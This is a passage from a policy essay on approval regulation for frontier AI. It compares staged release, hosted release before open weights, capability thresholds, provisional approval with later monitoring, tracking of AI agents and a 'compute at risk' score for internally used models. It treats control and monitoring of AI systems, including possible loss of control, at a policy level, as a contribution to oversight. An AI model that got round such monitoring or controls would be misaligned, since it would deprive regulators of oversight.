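A developer can also release a model in steps, first to organisations that protect important systems and then to everyone. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and Sexton would make it part of the approval process. The delay then does less harm because some users benefit at once, and they can repair their software before attackers get the model.

Staged release therefore suits cyber risks better than biological ones, because developers can patch software in a few weeks but nobody can make people immune to a pathogen that quickly. Its usefulness also depends on who chooses the first users. Large American companies are the obvious candidates, but a hospital in Canada may need the model just as much.

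A developer could offer an open-weight model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing its weights. Officials and users would have time to find faults while the developer could still switch the model off. If this raised the share of severe flaws caught before publication from 50% to 80%, the expected harm prevented would rise from $250 million to $400 million. Users who want open weights for privacy or research would have to wait, but everyone else could use the hosted version.

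### Approval only above a capability threshold

Risk probably varies a lot between models, so a government can save money by reviewing only the most dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 20 hosted models a year. Two have a 5% chance of a severe flaw and the other 18 have about a 0.6% chance, for an average of 1%. Requiring approval for all 20 would cost about $2.4 billion and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Requiring it for only the two riskiest models would cost about $240 million and prevent $500 million.

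Officials would have to know which two they were, and the usual compute thresholds wouldn't reliably identify them, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also warns. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, partly because developers may soon update a model's weights continually.

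The two approaches can work together. A law could cover every large developer, make each one run a short screening test on all its new models, and require approval only for models with a dangerous score. This depends on a good screening test, which testers could probably write for hacking but not yet for loss of control.

### Approval with later monitoring

A government can also approve a model provisionally and check it again as people use it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harm becomes clear only after they begin, when stopping them is costly. It examines when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision. Such a promise might make sense for two companies that have combined their factories. It makes much less sense for a hosted model, which the developer can restrict quickly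 and which may gain new abilities after approval. But customers come to depend on a model over time, so a review after one month would be less disruptive than a review after a year.

Officials can only monitor AI systems they can find. According to WLRN, the proposed bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST, the government's standards agency, to develop ways to discover AI agents, identify who built them and track what they do. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider approval for frontier AI and lists reforms they should pursue before applying it.

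Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank regulation, where riskier banks must hold more capital. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, and one of its measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. If Larch connected a model to more of its computers and the model's reach rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score would rise fivefold. Larch would then have to add safeguards, such as more audits or tighter limits on the model's network access. Outside testing would lower the requirements, and would lower them further if the testers had deeper access. Mehta provisionally counts an hour of testing with full access to the model five times as much as an hour of sending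 it ordinary requests.

This approach works well for models that change often, because the safeguards tighten without anyone making a new yes-or-no decision. It works less well for sudden dangers, so Mehta adds a trigger that tightens controls at once if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. This again requires a test that officials can trust. The score also relies on training compute, which has become a poor guide to ability, and on estimates of autonomy and reach, which developers would have an incentive to understate.
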